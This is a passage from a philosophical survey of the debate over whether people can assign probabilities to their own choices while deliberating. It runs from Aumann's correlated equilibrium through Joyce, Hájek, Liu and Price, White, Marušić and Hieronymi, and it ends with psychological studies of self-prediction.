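Levi's other main target was a result in game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what several people do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asked why rational players should end up in such an equilibrium, and argued for a more general kind. One of his examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers, Ann and Tom, approach each other and each can give way or drive on. The table gives Ann's payoff first.

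| | Tom gives way | Tom drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium only Ann gives way, and in another only Tom does. In a third, each gives way with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔.

They can do better with a mediator. The mediator picks one of the three squares other than 0, 0, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. If the mediator tells Ann to drive on, she knows that Tom has been told to give way, so driving on gets her 7 instead of 6. If the mediator tells her to give way, Tom is equally likely to have been told to drive on or to give way, so giving way is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and driving on is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Ann should follow her instruction if she expects Tom to follow his, and the same goes for Tom. This is a correlated equilibrium, and each of them can expect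 (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

Aumann proved that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator, with private information replacing the mediator's instructions. In his model, a complete description of the world includes what every player does. The players start out agreeing on the probability of each description, and then each receives some private information. If each player always chooses the act with the highest expected payoff given her information, the probabilities of their combined acts form a correlated equilibrium.

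Levi objected that the players' starting probabilities include probabilities for their own acts. Three of the squares have a probability of 1/3 each, and Ann gives way in two of them, so she starts with a credence of 2/3 that she will give way. Aumann also assumes common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all the players know that all of them are rational, all know that all know this, and so on. Ann therefore knows that she is rational, and if she can work out which act is rational, she knows what she will do.

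Aumann had anticipated some of this. He says the model describes the situation as an outside observer would see it, and includes Ann's act because Tom doesn't know what she will do. When Ann draws conclusions about Tom, she uses the information that led to her choice as evidence, not the choice itself.

This answers much of Levi's objection. An observer can assign a probability of 2/3 to Ann giving way, just as Ruth's sister can assign one to Ruth taking the job. Ann can do the same before she receives her private information, because her choice is then still in the future. But the model also assumes that once Ann has her information, she knows what she will do, at the very time she is supposed to be comparing her options. The weak thesis rules out this knowledge while she is still deliberating.

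In *Prediction, Bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998), Levi discusses a more basic doubt, which Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey had raised in the 1980s. They argued that rationality requires players to maximise expected utility, but doesn't determine what probabilities they should give to other people's moves. Whether Tom is rational, and whether he thinks Ann is, are empirical questions. Rational players need not end up in any particular equilibrium. Aumann replied that Kadane and Larkey had overlooked each player's need to consider how the others are reasoning about her.

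*Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) supports correlated equilibrium with a different argument from Aumann's. The argument takes the principle that nobody should accept bets which together guarantee a loss and extends it to groups of players. It also needs a weaker assumption than Aumann's about the probabilities that players share.

### Believing only that the others are rational

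Rabinowicz thinks that most of game theory can do without common knowledge of rationality. Following a suggestion by Schick, he replaces it with mutual belief. Each player believes that everyone else is rational, believes that everyone believes this about everyone else, and so on. In a game between Ann and Tom, for example, Ann believes that Tom is rational and that he thinks she is. She doesn't have to believe that Tom is right about her, so she doesn't have to predict her own choice.

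The replacement has to be belief rather than knowledge, because people can only know what is true. If Ann knew that Tom knew she was rational, she would know that she was rational, and the original difficulty would return.

Mutual belief is enough for many games in which each player moves once, but a player who will move again may need to predict her own later choice. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, Ann can stop the game, giving each player 9, or let it continue. Tom can then stop it, giving each player 0, or let it continue to Ann's last move, when she can choose 10 for each player or 0 for each. Even if Ann is sure that Tom will let the game continue, she should let it continue at her first move only if her credence that she will later choose the 10s is above 0.9. Levi allows her to have this credence, but Schick, who extends the weak thesis to later choices, doesn't allow her to be certain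 of her last move.

Forgetful players are a harder case for Levi. Rabinowicz mentions the "absentminded driver", a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. The driver reaches a turning but can't tell whether he has already passed an identical one. To decide whether to turn off, he may need to estimate how likely he is to turn off at the other turning. But he knows he has the same beliefs and decides in the same way at both turnings, so the estimate also applies to the choice he is making now. Levi allows people to predict their other choices, but here that prediction would also give the driver an act credence for his present choice.

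The economist Itzhak Gilboa thought the trouble lay in how theorists represent knowledge. His *Can Free Choice Be Known?* (1993) starts from the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in Gaifman's article, two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the players are rational and identical, they might reason that they must make the same choice, so they can only get 10 each or 1 each and should cooperate.

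Gaifman rejects this argument because a player who uses it treats her own choosing as a reason. If she concludes that her twin will cooperate, she can get 11 by defecting. He adds that similarity alone doesn't make one player's choice evidence about the other's. If you toss two identical coins in separate rooms, you learn nothing about one result from the other.

Gilboa published the paper in 1999 in a volume that Jeffrey and Skyrms helped to edit. His conclusion doesn't depend on whether the players should cooperate. He thinks the example points to a possible inconsistency in the standard ways of formalising knowledge and decision, and that theorists should be careful not to assume that people know their own choices. His warning is about knowledge, so it supports something like the weak thesis and is compatible with Ruth's credence of 0.8. It also applies to Aumann's model, in which Ann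 knows which act she will choose and still has to work out what she would get by choosing the other.

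## 2002 to 2019: Whether the two sides mean the same thing

Levi held that Ruth cannot treat both options as open while using a probability that she will take the job. In a 2002 reply, Joyce argued almost the reverse, that Ruth cannot see herself as free unless she has beliefs about what she will decide. But Joyce and Levi may have meant different things by "belief", and part of the later debate is over how much of their dispute is only about words.

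### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce distinguishes Ruth's decision to take the job from her taking it. To see the choice as under her control, she has to believe that she will take the job if she decides to and won't if she decides not to. Suppose her credence that she will decide to take it is 0.7. Then her credence that she will take it is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

So if she has credences about her decisions and thinks they control what she does, she has act credences too.

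Joyce thinks Ruth needs credences about her decisions because they are part of how she reaches them. Liu and Price report that he describes deliberation as a process in which Ruth's confidence that she will decide to take the job rises as the job looks better and falls as it looks worse. On his account, she has made her decision when she becomes certain.

This sounds like wishful thinking, since Ruth seems to believe she will take the job just because she likes the salary. Joyce answers that beliefs about one's own decisions make themselves true. If becoming certain is how Ruth decides, her certainty is correct as soon as she has it. He takes this idea from the philosopher David Velleman, who argued that if believing either of two things would make it true, a person may believe whichever she likes. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Velleman identifies a decision with a belief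 about the action, while Joyce identifies it with a belief about the decision itself. If Ruth decides to accept but her letter gets lost, a belief that the school will receive it is false, but her belief that she decided to accept is still true.

Joyce also draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which compares a shopping list with a detective's record of what the shopper buys. If the shopper brings home margarine instead of butter, a detective who wrote "butter" should correct the record, but the shopper can't fix the mistake by changing the list. Beliefs are usually like the record and intentions like the list, but Joyce thinks Ruth's belief about her decision is like both.

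In Joyce's account, these beliefs help explain what Ruth does but don't justify it. He agrees with Levi that she can't reason "I will probably take the job, so I should". The salary and the commute are her reasons, and her growing confidence is part of how those reasons cause her to act.

Joyce (2007) went further in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, concluding that a deliberating person may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. He was replying to Jeffrey, who had come to think that Newcomb's problem is not a real decision, because anyone facing it has too much evidence linking her choice to the prediction to see herself as choosing freely. Joyce argued that she creates new evidence by making up her mind, and that this outweighs the old evidence. His conclusion applies only to a choice she is making now, and only if she thinks the outcome depends entirely on her decision.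 Ruth may ignore the fact that she has accepted every previous offer when she decides whether to accept this one, but she must consider her record of dropping training courses when she estimates whether she will finish one next year.

Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilling beliefs explain why Ruth may disregard her past behaviour. They imagine a coin with "The coin has landed this side up" written on each face. Whichever sentence shows after the toss is true, however unlikely that result was. But before the toss, someone can have evidence that the coin favours heads, and has no reason to ignore it. Similarly, Ruth's belief on Friday may make itself true without giving her any reason on Tuesday to disregard her past behaviour.

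### Credences that vanish and return

Hájek's first argument against the strong thesis is that a deliberating person is uncertain what she will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. He also objects that, under the thesis, Ruth must give up her Monday credence of 0.8 when she starts to deliberate on Tuesday, and can have a credence again once she has decided on Friday. Rabinowicz had already complained that starting to deliberate gives her no reason to drop her credence. Hájek adds that dropping it conflicts with the standard Bayesian theory, which requires a person to revise her credences in response to evidence.

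Hájek finds a similar conflict with the principle that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. If Ruth knows on Monday that she will have no credence on Tuesday, there is no average for her 0.8 to match.

He also thinks people can plainly judge some of their options more likely than others while they deliberate. He is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. If someone is choosing between two universities and one adds $10,000 to its offer, it is natural for her to think she has become more likely to go there, even though she hasn't decided yet.

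In another of his cases, someone doesn't know whose choice she is studying. Suppose Ruth reads an anonymous file about a teacher with a job offer and assigns a probability of 0.8 to the teacher accepting it. Then she discovers that she is the teacher. She now knows more than she did, but under the strong thesis she must give up her credence. If she has two files and knows only that one of them is about her, she can't safely have a credence about either teacher's choice, so the thesis also prevents her from predicting a stranger's choice.

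If a person can have no credence about what he will choose, he must also lack credences about some other things. Hájek had already objected that a man choosing between Italy and Iraq could then have no opinion about whether his wife will worry. If the man also has a twin who he thinks will choose as he does, he can have no credence about the twin's choice. Even a credence of 0.9 that he will go on holiday somewhere is a problem, because it implies that his credence in going to Italy, which he supposedly lacks, is at most 0.9.

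### Hájek's answers to the arguments for the thesis

Some arguments for the strong thesis appeal to agency, the capacity to act for reasons. Price had argued that a deliberating person has, from her own point of view, no evidence about how she will choose, and later that her authority over her own actions trumps any such evidence. Hájek replies that she usually has more evidence than other people. If her authority trumps the evidence that other people use, they are the ones who should give up their credences. He also considers an argument, discussed by Jennie Louise, that predicting what you will do means regarding yourself as an object pushed around by causes. But Ruth's sister can predict what Ruth will do by imagining herself in Ruth's place and thinking about Ruth's reasons, without denying that Ruth is an agent.

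Levi argues that if a person assigned probabilities to her own acts, the rules of choice would have nothing to exclude. Hájek replies that a rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain of that, she may need time to work out which of two options is rational, and until then both remain possible as far as she knows. Levi could reply that an ideally rational person would see the answer immediately. But then she would never deliberate, so Hájek suggests that the slogan should be "rationality crowds out deliberation".

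Hájek rejects the assumption that a credence is a betting rate. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. But this doesn't show he had no credence before someone offered him the bet.

There are two replies to Spohn's argument that act credences are useless in decisions. One is that some theories use them, including Skyrms's model of deliberation and a part of game theory in which players allow for a tiny probability that they themselves will make a mistake. The other is that credences mainly record how uncertain a person is, and she can be uncertain about something whether or not it matters to her decision.

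Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, develops this second answer. Savage's theory doesn't use how much a person would like events she can't influence, but people still have preferences about them. Ruth can hope for a dry Saturday even if her decisions can't affect the weather. So if a theory of choice doesn't use an attitude, that is a poor reason to think nobody has it.

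Elliott's main subject is representation theorems. Savage's theorem shows that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy certain conditions, we can describe her as maximising expected utility with one particular set of credences that obey the rules of probability. Some philosophers use this to argue that a rational person's credences must obey those rules. But the theorem gives her credences only for sets of states, and Savage's states leave open what she will do. If the states are "rain" and "no rain", no combination of them amounts to "Ruth takes the job". So the theorem doesn't show that her credence that she will take the job, if she has one, fits with her other credences.

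Defenders of the strong thesis can welcome this result, because they think no such credence exists. Elliott disagrees. He knows that he usually chooses a drink with caffeine, and sees no reason to lose that confidence when he chooses. He allows that deliberation may stop people from using such credences, or from being aware of them, without eliminating the credences.

### Vavova's marathon

In *Deliberation and Prediction*, Vavova accepts most of Hájek's criticisms but says that he attacks the wrong version of the thesis. She adapts an example from Berislav Marušić. A woman thinking of running a marathon has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. On this evidence, she should expect to give up training. But it is hard to resolve sincerely to do something you expect not to do. It seems she must believe against her evidence, make an insincere resolution, or never attempt anything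 difficult. Vavova raises the same problem for women considering a career in philosophy who know how many women leave it.

She then compares the runner with someone who would certainly keep up the training but has only a 30% chance of winning the lottery for a place in the race. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women. But the first woman can decide to keep training, whereas the second can't decide to win the lottery.

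This comparison leads to the argument about agency that Vavova thinks Hájek parodied instead of answering. If the first runner treats her 30% like the odds of a lottery, she treats something that is up to her as if it weren't. That is a factual mistake, and it may also cause her to fail. On the version of the thesis Vavova finds most plausible, the runner may have a credence of 0.3, but she should not use it to deliberate the way an onlooker would use it to predict. She can still use the evidence to decide how to train, just as a smoker who knows quitting is hard can avoid trying during a stressful month.

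Vavova sketches two ways to make this more precise. The runner might be more than 30% confident that she will succeed, even though she accepts that her chance is 30%. Or she might keep the estimate of 30% but be less sure of it than of a lottery's odds. The first suggestion conflicts with the principle that a person who knows the chance of something should adopt that chance as her credence. The second avoids this conflict but doesn't explain why control over an outcome should weaken the evidence about it.

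Her version also applies to different cases from Levi's. She says it applies to the extent that an action is difficult, so it hardly applies to choosing a wine. The runner is mostly uncertain about whether she will get up and train on many later mornings, and Levi already allows people to predict their later choices.

### Where Liu and Price think the dispute is about words

Liu and Price start from Ramsey's theory, which infers a person's credences from her choices among bets. Suppose Ruth can accept a bet that pays her 10 if it rains and costs her 10 if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is 0.6, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 to her. To measure her credence that she will accept it, we would have to offer a second bet, say one that pays her 5 if she accepts the first and costs her 5 if she doesn't. But she can accept both, which together are worth 7 to her. The second bet has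 made the first more attractive without showing how likely she thought she was to accept it. Ramsey's theory uses her choices as the evidence for her credences, so it cannot assign her a credence about the choice itself.

But a richer theory can easily add one. Suppose Ruth's phone uses her purchases and restaurant bookings to estimate what she will probably do. If we count Ruth and her phone as one agent, that agent has act credences while Ruth is deliberating. Liu and Price use this example to show that the answer depends on what we mean by "agent" and "credence". They don't think it refutes Levi.

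They explain the disagreement between Joyce and Levi in the same way. As Ruth moves towards taking the job, Joyce and Levi can agree that something in her mind is getting stronger. Joyce counts it as a belief about what she will decide, while Ramsey would have called it an intention. Joyce and Levi also agree that she doesn't decide by studying evidence about her past behaviour. Levi's rule against prediction and Joyce's permission to ignore evidence are therefore nearly equivalent.

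This works better for Joyce than for Hájek or Rabinowicz. Hájek and Rabinowicz defend an ordinary credence, like the 0.8 that Ruth had on Monday from evidence about herself, and describing it in different terms does not make it an intention.

### Transparency and the arrivals board

Liu and Price use Richard Moran's work on transparency to explain why deliberation should exclude evidence of this kind. If someone asks Ruth whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she tries to remember what she thought. But if someone asks whether she believes it is raining now, she looks out of the window, answering a question about herself by considering the weather. Moran thinks the same is true of action. When someone asks Ruth what she is going to do about the job, she normally answers by thinking about the job, and then knows what she will do because she has decided.

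Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, imagine a landlady who asks her guest at breakfast whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast. The second question would make sense if it were about tomorrow, but since it is about today, he can only take it as a repeat of the first.

They also use this article to answer Hájek's complaint about vanishing credences. Suppose a detective, Marple, is 75% confident at lunch that the butler is guilty, then discovers new evidence and walks round the garden thinking about it. During the walk, it would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she has not yet reached a new figure. Such a gap is ordinary while someone is updating, and if deliberation is also a kind of updating, Ruth's missing credence is just as ordinary.

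The comparison shows that a gap in someone's credences need not be a serious problem for probability theory. But Marple has new evidence to think about, whereas Ruth may start deliberating without any. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and use transparency to explain it. They also accept that Marple might remember her old figure and regard it as out of date, and they consider whether to call it a credence another question about words.

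However, Ruth can still use her old figure in the usual way to make other decisions while she deliberates about the job. Suppose that on Wednesday, with the job undecided, she can buy a year's bus pass for 60. It will be worthless if she moves, but if she stays without one she will spend 160 on fares. If her credence in taking the job is 0.8, going without the pass will cost her 0.2 × 160 = 32 on average. That is less than 60, so she shouldn't buy it.

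Liu and Price could reply that Ruth is not weighing up the job when she thinks about the bus pass. They distinguish the whole process of making up one's mind from the steps in which a person revises her intention, and they allow her to form credences between those steps. If the thesis applies only to the steps, it allows Ruth to predict her choice at most times during the week.

### Switching between predicting and choosing

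Rabinowicz describes a reading that fits this reply. Ruth can think of taking the job as something to predict or as something to choose, and can switch freely between the two, but she can't do both at once. The idea goes back to Kant, who held that we can see an action either as a natural event with causes or as something we do freely. People often compare this to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit but never both at once.

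Hájek thinks the comparison is misleading. Seeing a duck is an experience, but a person can have a credence without thinking about it. He adds that groups also deliberate, and they have no experiences to switch between. He reports that Price has more recently suggested that a deliberating person keeps her act credences but "mutes" them, so that they don't guide her choice. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, because a person who mutes a credence still has it.

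Whether people can predict and choose at the same moment may depend partly on how their minds work. Liu and Price imagine two machines that make random choices. One tosses a coin inside itself and can keep estimating how the coin will land. The other must unplug its whole processor and toss that, so it can't estimate anything until the processor is back in place. If choosing takes up all of a person's attention, she is like the second machine. But that would be a fact about human beings, and other agents might be built differently.

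Hieronymi rejects the idea of separate points of view altogether. She imagines paying neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, but remains confident that they will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go, and gets up. Her opponent must say that she had lost her confidence, or lost sight of it, by the time she decided. Hieronymi sees no reason to believe this.

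She thinks people confuse being certain about an outcome with being unable to affect it. Someone with a 30% chance of developing a fatal genetic illness may be unable to affect whether they fall ill, so they have no decision to make even though the outcome is uncertain. In the case of the walk, the outcome is certain but still depends on a decision. On this view, the belief that deciding won't affect an outcome is what makes deliberating about it pointless, and a high act credence doesn't imply that belief.

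### Whether evidence about oneself can be a reason

Even when the words are clear, people still disagree about whether Ruth may use evidence about what she will choose as a reason when she chooses. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and predicts that he will gamble it away. He agrees that he should spend it on something better, but insists that he is only forecasting, and that anyone who knows him would say the same. His forecast may be well founded, but it seems wrong for him to offer it in place of a decision.

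He can still use the evidence. For example, he could ask his sister to look after the money because he knows that he gambles. Hieronymi points out that a tennis player might decide to throw a match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength. In both cases the prediction affects which option is better.

Joyce's fallacy is different. Ruth learns nothing about the salary or the commute from her credence of 0.8 that she will take the job, so that credence doesn't make taking the job any better. Liu and Price consider someone who does what she predicted in order to prove herself right. They answer that this person's reason is having made the prediction, not the credence. While she is deliberating, they say, her act credences have to come from her reasons, so using one as a reason would get the order backwards.

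But in Death in Damascus the man's credence that he will choose Aleppo does affect which city is better. Joyce's 2002 reply ruled out using an act's probability to calculate its expected utility, yet his later treatment of such cases relies on that probability indirectly, as evidence about where Death will be. Levi and Gaifman would not allow even this indirect use. The dispute is substantive, because if the man may not use that credence, he needs some other way to judge where Death is likely to be before he can compare the two cities.

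## 1980 to 2026: Predicting what one will do later

The man in Damascus is choosing now, but most plans and promises concern choices that people will make later. Ruth may accept the job on Friday and wonder whether she will still be in it in two years. Most defenders of the strong thesis, including Levi, let her assign a probability to staying that long. Ramsey too thought that only a person's present action has a special status for that person.

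Schick disagrees. According to Rabinowicz, Schick argues that people can agonise over a future act long before the time comes, so the act is already an option for them. If Ruth can deliberate now about staying for two years, the weak thesis applies and she cannot be certain that she will stay.

### A player who has to predict herself

Rabinowicz uses the three-move game between Ann and Tom to argue against Schick's claim that decision theory and game theory could manage without such predictions. Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, working out the last move first. At the last move, Ann will prefer 10 to 0. Tom expects this and gets nothing if he stops the game, so he will pass it back to her. Ann should therefore give up the 9 she could have at the start, but only if she too expects to choose the 10s.

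Schick forbids only certainty, though. With a credence of 0.95, continuing is worth 9.5, which is more than the 9 Ann can have now, so she can still reach the best result. Schick's rule would leave her worse off only if stopping were worth nearly 10. A strong thesis about later choices would be a bigger problem for Ann, because she would have no credence about her last move and so could not compare continuing with stopping.

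### Professor Procrastinate

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a more familiar problem in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate, the best person for the job, to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, though only his own choices would stop him. That would be worse for everyone than declining, which would let the editor ask someone else.

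Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If q is his credence that he would write the review if he accepted, accepting has an expected value of 10q, so he should accept only if q is above 0.6. If he has written three of the last ten reviews he agreed to write, and sets q at 0.3, accepting has an expected value of 3 and he should decline.

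Procrastinate can make this calculation without breaking Levi's rule, for the same reason that Ruth can predict whether she will finish her training course. His options today are to accept or decline, and writing becomes an option only when the book arrives. Stephen White makes this point about Spohn and Levi in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, and concludes that their argument does not apply to most cases where people need to manage their own weaknesses.

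The calculation may still look like an excuse. Philosophers called possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to accept, because he could accept and then write the review. Actualists say that he ought to decline, because he would not in fact write it. David Enoch gives an example that seems to support the possibilists. If someone tells you that you ought to save a drowning child, it is no answer to say that you aren't going to.

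White replies that this is a bad answer because it appeals to what a person is unwilling to do now. A person's reasons for acting can't depend on what she is willing to do at the time, or she could get rid of any reason by refusing to act on it. But they can depend on what she will be willing to do later. So Procrastinate can defend declining by saying that he will be unwilling to write when the book arrives, but not by saying that he is unwilling to accept.

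### Likely failure as a sign of difficulty

Berislav Marušić thinks people make a mistake when they forecast matters that are up to them. He calls this "epistemic evasion" in a 2015 book that White quotes. A person commits it if she settles whether she will do something by looking at evidence about herself when she should be weighing the reasons for and against doing it.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler explain the idea with a version of the marathon case in which a woman faces both kinds of uncertainty. She has an 80% chance of winning a place by lottery and, if she wins one, an 80% chance of running. She can sensibly decide to run if she gets a place, but deciding to run if she runs would not be a decision.

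She can also make her plan conditional on having a sound ankle, but not on wanting to get out of bed on the day. An injury would be a reason not to run, whereas wanting to stay in bed would only be a reason to try harder. On this view, evidence that she may give up shows how difficult the project is. She should use it to decide whether the race is worth the trouble and then to plan her training, not to calculate the chance that she will run. She might, for example, join a running group or spend the last week watching films about runners.

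Marušić and Schwenkler argue against doing both. If the runner decides to join the group because it gives her an 80% chance of success, she seems to conclude both that she will run and that there is a 20% chance she won't, which they find incoherent. This is less clearly incoherent if "I will run" expresses an intention and the 20% is a credence. They answer that a person's intentions still have to fit with her beliefs, but many people intend to do things they think they may fail to do.

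Marušić and Schwenkler's account of knowledge makes the ban harder to defend. They compare the runner to someone who often makes mistakes in long sums done by hand but gets this one right. The evidence of her past mistakes prevents her from knowing the answer, even though her working is correct. In the same way, they say, the 20% chance of failure can prevent the runner from knowing that she will run. If the evidence is good enough to prevent her from knowing this, it seems that it should also lower her confidence.

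They reply that ordinary beliefs have to reflect the facts, but that a decision is supposed to settle them. An election result doesn't depend on the reasoning of someone who predicts it from the polls, whereas whether the runner will run does depend on her own reasoning. But it also depends on what she decides on many later mornings. White makes a similar objection. A person who expects to abandon a resolution admits that she can't settle the matter today, but she doesn't deny that she will settle it later or that she will be responsible when she does.

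Marušić also worries that people who rely on self-prediction will confuse how important a reason is with how likely it is to move them. White answers with the case of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in to confess, he will probably walk out again without saying a word. Suppose that a confession is worth 100, a wasted visit costs 2, and the chance that he will confess is 10%. Going in is then worth

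0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 2 = 8.2,

which is better than staying outside. The sum gives the confession its full importance, even though Green will probably not make it.

### White's rule against profiting from one's own failings

But expected value alone seems to allow too much. In one of White's cases, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one out sooner or later, so he decides that he may as well tell it now, when it will make him popular. Suppose keeping the secret for good is worth 10, telling it now is worth 1, and letting it out later for no benefit is worth 0. If he has only a 5% chance of keeping it, staying silent now has an expected value of 0.5, which is less than the value of telling.

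White blocks this reasoning with what he calls an anti-opportunism constraint. A person who expects to fail may choose the second-best option, but only for reasons that do not compete with the best one. Pierre's popularity is a reason to tell the secret instead of keeping it, and his duty to his friend already outweighs that reason. His popularity still doesn't count when he is likely to fail in his duty. Without that reason, telling the secret now is worth 0, so he should stay silent and try to keep it.

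But suppose Pierre expects that if he doesn't tell the secret now, he will blurt it out later, when it would harm his friend far more. White thinks that in this case Pierre may tell it now. Pierre's reason for telling it is to protect his friend's reputation, which keeping the secret for good would also protect.

The rule lets Procrastinate decline so that someone else will review the book. It doesn't let him decline because he would like a free month, since the reasons for writing the review already outweigh that.

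White is less sure what to say about Patty, who is giving up smoking, and not for the first time. She keeps an almost full packet because she will probably start again and would like to save $10. Her thrift doesn't compete with giving up, so the rule allows it, but she doesn't seem to be taking her attempt seriously. White considers a further rule, that people should give less weight to the downsides of steps that would help them keep a resolution. This rule may not be needed, because if throwing the packet away raises her chance of giving up by one percentage point, and giving up is worth $5,000 to her, the gain is $50 and the cost is at most $10.

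### Certainty about a decision that is still to come

Hieronymi's paper, a draft dated April 2026, starts instead with people who predict that they will do what they think they should. One of her examples, the trusted friend who is sure that you will adopt a child, conflicts with Ginet's claim that nobody can know a decision before making it. She adds that such certainty can be a reason to act. Someone might decide to expose wrongdoing at her company partly because she is certain that she won't back down later.

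An opponent might say that a person who is deciding has to see the future as open, and so can't be certain of it. Hieronymi answers, as she does about the morning walk, that the future only has to depend on what the person decides. The person also doesn't have to take the alternative seriously. Someone working out whether twice two is four rules out the answer "no" without having to imagine a world in which that answer is true.

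Hieronymi also thinks it would be strange if you had to set your friend's prediction aside to decide. As you see the reasons for adopting, you find that your friend was right about you, so your confidence in the prediction should grow. This argument is most convincing while the decision is still some way off, when it counts against Ginet but not against Levi, who allows predictions of later choices. Hieronymi thinks your certainty can last until you decide, which Levi would reject.

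Hieronymi thinks prediction causes trouble only when a person expects to make a decision that they now think is wrong. Procrastinate has reasons to write the review, but the evidence suggests that he won't. In her view, the best remedy is to change the evidence. He could bet someone that he will finish the review on time, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If nothing like this would work, she thinks he should decline the review. Accepting it and simply resolving to try harder would be irresponsible, because other people would suffer if he failed.

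Even when Procrastinate finds a good strategy, something is still wrong, because he has to plan around his later decisions as if someone else were going to make them. Hieronymi regards this as ordinary weakness of will, and thinks it is no more puzzling because he predicted it.

### Where the three disagree

White's phone call example shows the differences. It is Mother's Day, and the best thing you could do is call your mother and be kind to her. But when you talk on the phone, you usually end up saying something cruel. An email would disappoint her, though less than a cruel call would hurt her.

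White thinks you should probably send the email. You would be sending it to spare her feelings, and a kind call would do that too, so you are not taking advantage of your bad temper.

On Marušić's view, what you say to your mother is up to you, so you should decide what to say rather than try to predict it. You know from your record that a kind call will be difficult. You can ask whether the call is worth the effort and, if it is, prepare for the questions that usually annoy you. Marušić might still recommend the email if being kind would take more effort than the call is worth, but he could not recommend it merely because you will probably be cruel.

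Hieronymi agrees with White that you may send the email, and thinks Marušić misdescribes the problem. She thinks the problem is that you are unreliable, since a kind call might take very little effort if you could count on yourself to make it. She agrees with Marušić that your record should affect your plans, but sees no reason why it shouldn't also support a prediction.

Hieronymi differs from White over why Pierre is wrong to tell the secret for the sake of popularity. White objects that Pierre treats a flaw in his own character as luck. Hieronymi points out that Pierre also uses his weakness as a reason when he tells the secret early to limit the damage, and there is nothing wrong with that. She thinks telling it for popularity is wrong because he acts now on the kind of reason he would consider a poor one for betraying his friend later.

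This disagreement makes little difference to what Pierre should do, but the one with Marušić matters more. If a kind call would be well worth the effort but you would probably fail to be kind, Marušić would have you call, while White and Hieronymi would let you send the email.

### Asking for a forecast and getting an intention

The value of White's and Hieronymi's advice depends on how accurately people predict themselves. Procrastinate was right to decline because he used his record of three reviews in ten. If he had asked himself how strongly he meant to write this one, he might have answered 0.8. Accepting would then have seemed worth 8, and he would have accepted.

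Psychologists have found that people often underestimate how long they will take to finish a task. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, 37 students predicted when they would finish their theses. On average they expected to take 34 days and took 56. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they still predicted an average of only 49 days.

*On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) summarises and develops an explanation that Derek Koehler and Connie Poon offered in a 2006 paper. People estimate how likely they are to do something by starting from how strongly they intend to do it now. They may then adjust for other things that affect whether they will do it, but not by enough.

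In one of the 2006 studies, university students predicted whether they would give blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later. Their predictions closely matched the strength of their intentions. But only 20% gave blood, and stronger intentions raised the actual rate by much less than the students' predictions implied.

An experiment in the same paper separated intentions from the things that help people carry them out. Participants estimated how likely they were to take part in an online survey for a student's research project. The researchers told some that their help was crucial to the project and others only that it would be useful. Those who heard that it was crucial had stronger intentions and made higher predictions, but were hardly more likely to take part. A reminder just before the survey barely changed people's predictions but substantially increased the number who took part.

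People might forget about the obstacles. Poon and colleagues tested this on 211 shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project. The researchers had some of the shoppers think about obstacles and competing demands first. All the shoppers then predicted whether they would finish within 30 days, and 130 of them later reported what had happened. In a second study, 314 residents of the Waterloo region in Ontario named something they hoped to do within three months, such as redecorating a room or going away for a weekend, and 266 later reported whether they had done it.

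The researchers' evidence supported Koehler and Poon's explanation that people rely too heavily on their current intentions. People may know that plans go wrong and still give a forecast that is little more than a report of their plan. The researchers found no support for the idea that people overlook obstacles or play them down, and giving people's own ratings of the obstacles more weight in a statistical model did not help.

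This is roughly what one would expect if people answer questions about their own future in the transparent way Moran describes, by considering what to do. That method suits a choice they are making now, but it is a poor way to predict a choice weeks away, because today's intention is only one of the things that will affect what they do.

### Whether a forecast changes what people do

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman found that when people mispredict their own behavior, making the prediction can bring their later behavior closer to it. In one experiment at Indiana University, some people predicted whether they would agree, if asked, to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. They later received that request, as did a control group that had made no prediction.

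Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, collected the figures for this experiment and for two others in which Sherman asked people to do things they might want to refuse. The predictions and the later behavior come from the same people.

| Request | People in the experiment | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting | Agreed in the control group |
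|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect for charity for three hours | 91 | 48% | 31% | 4% |
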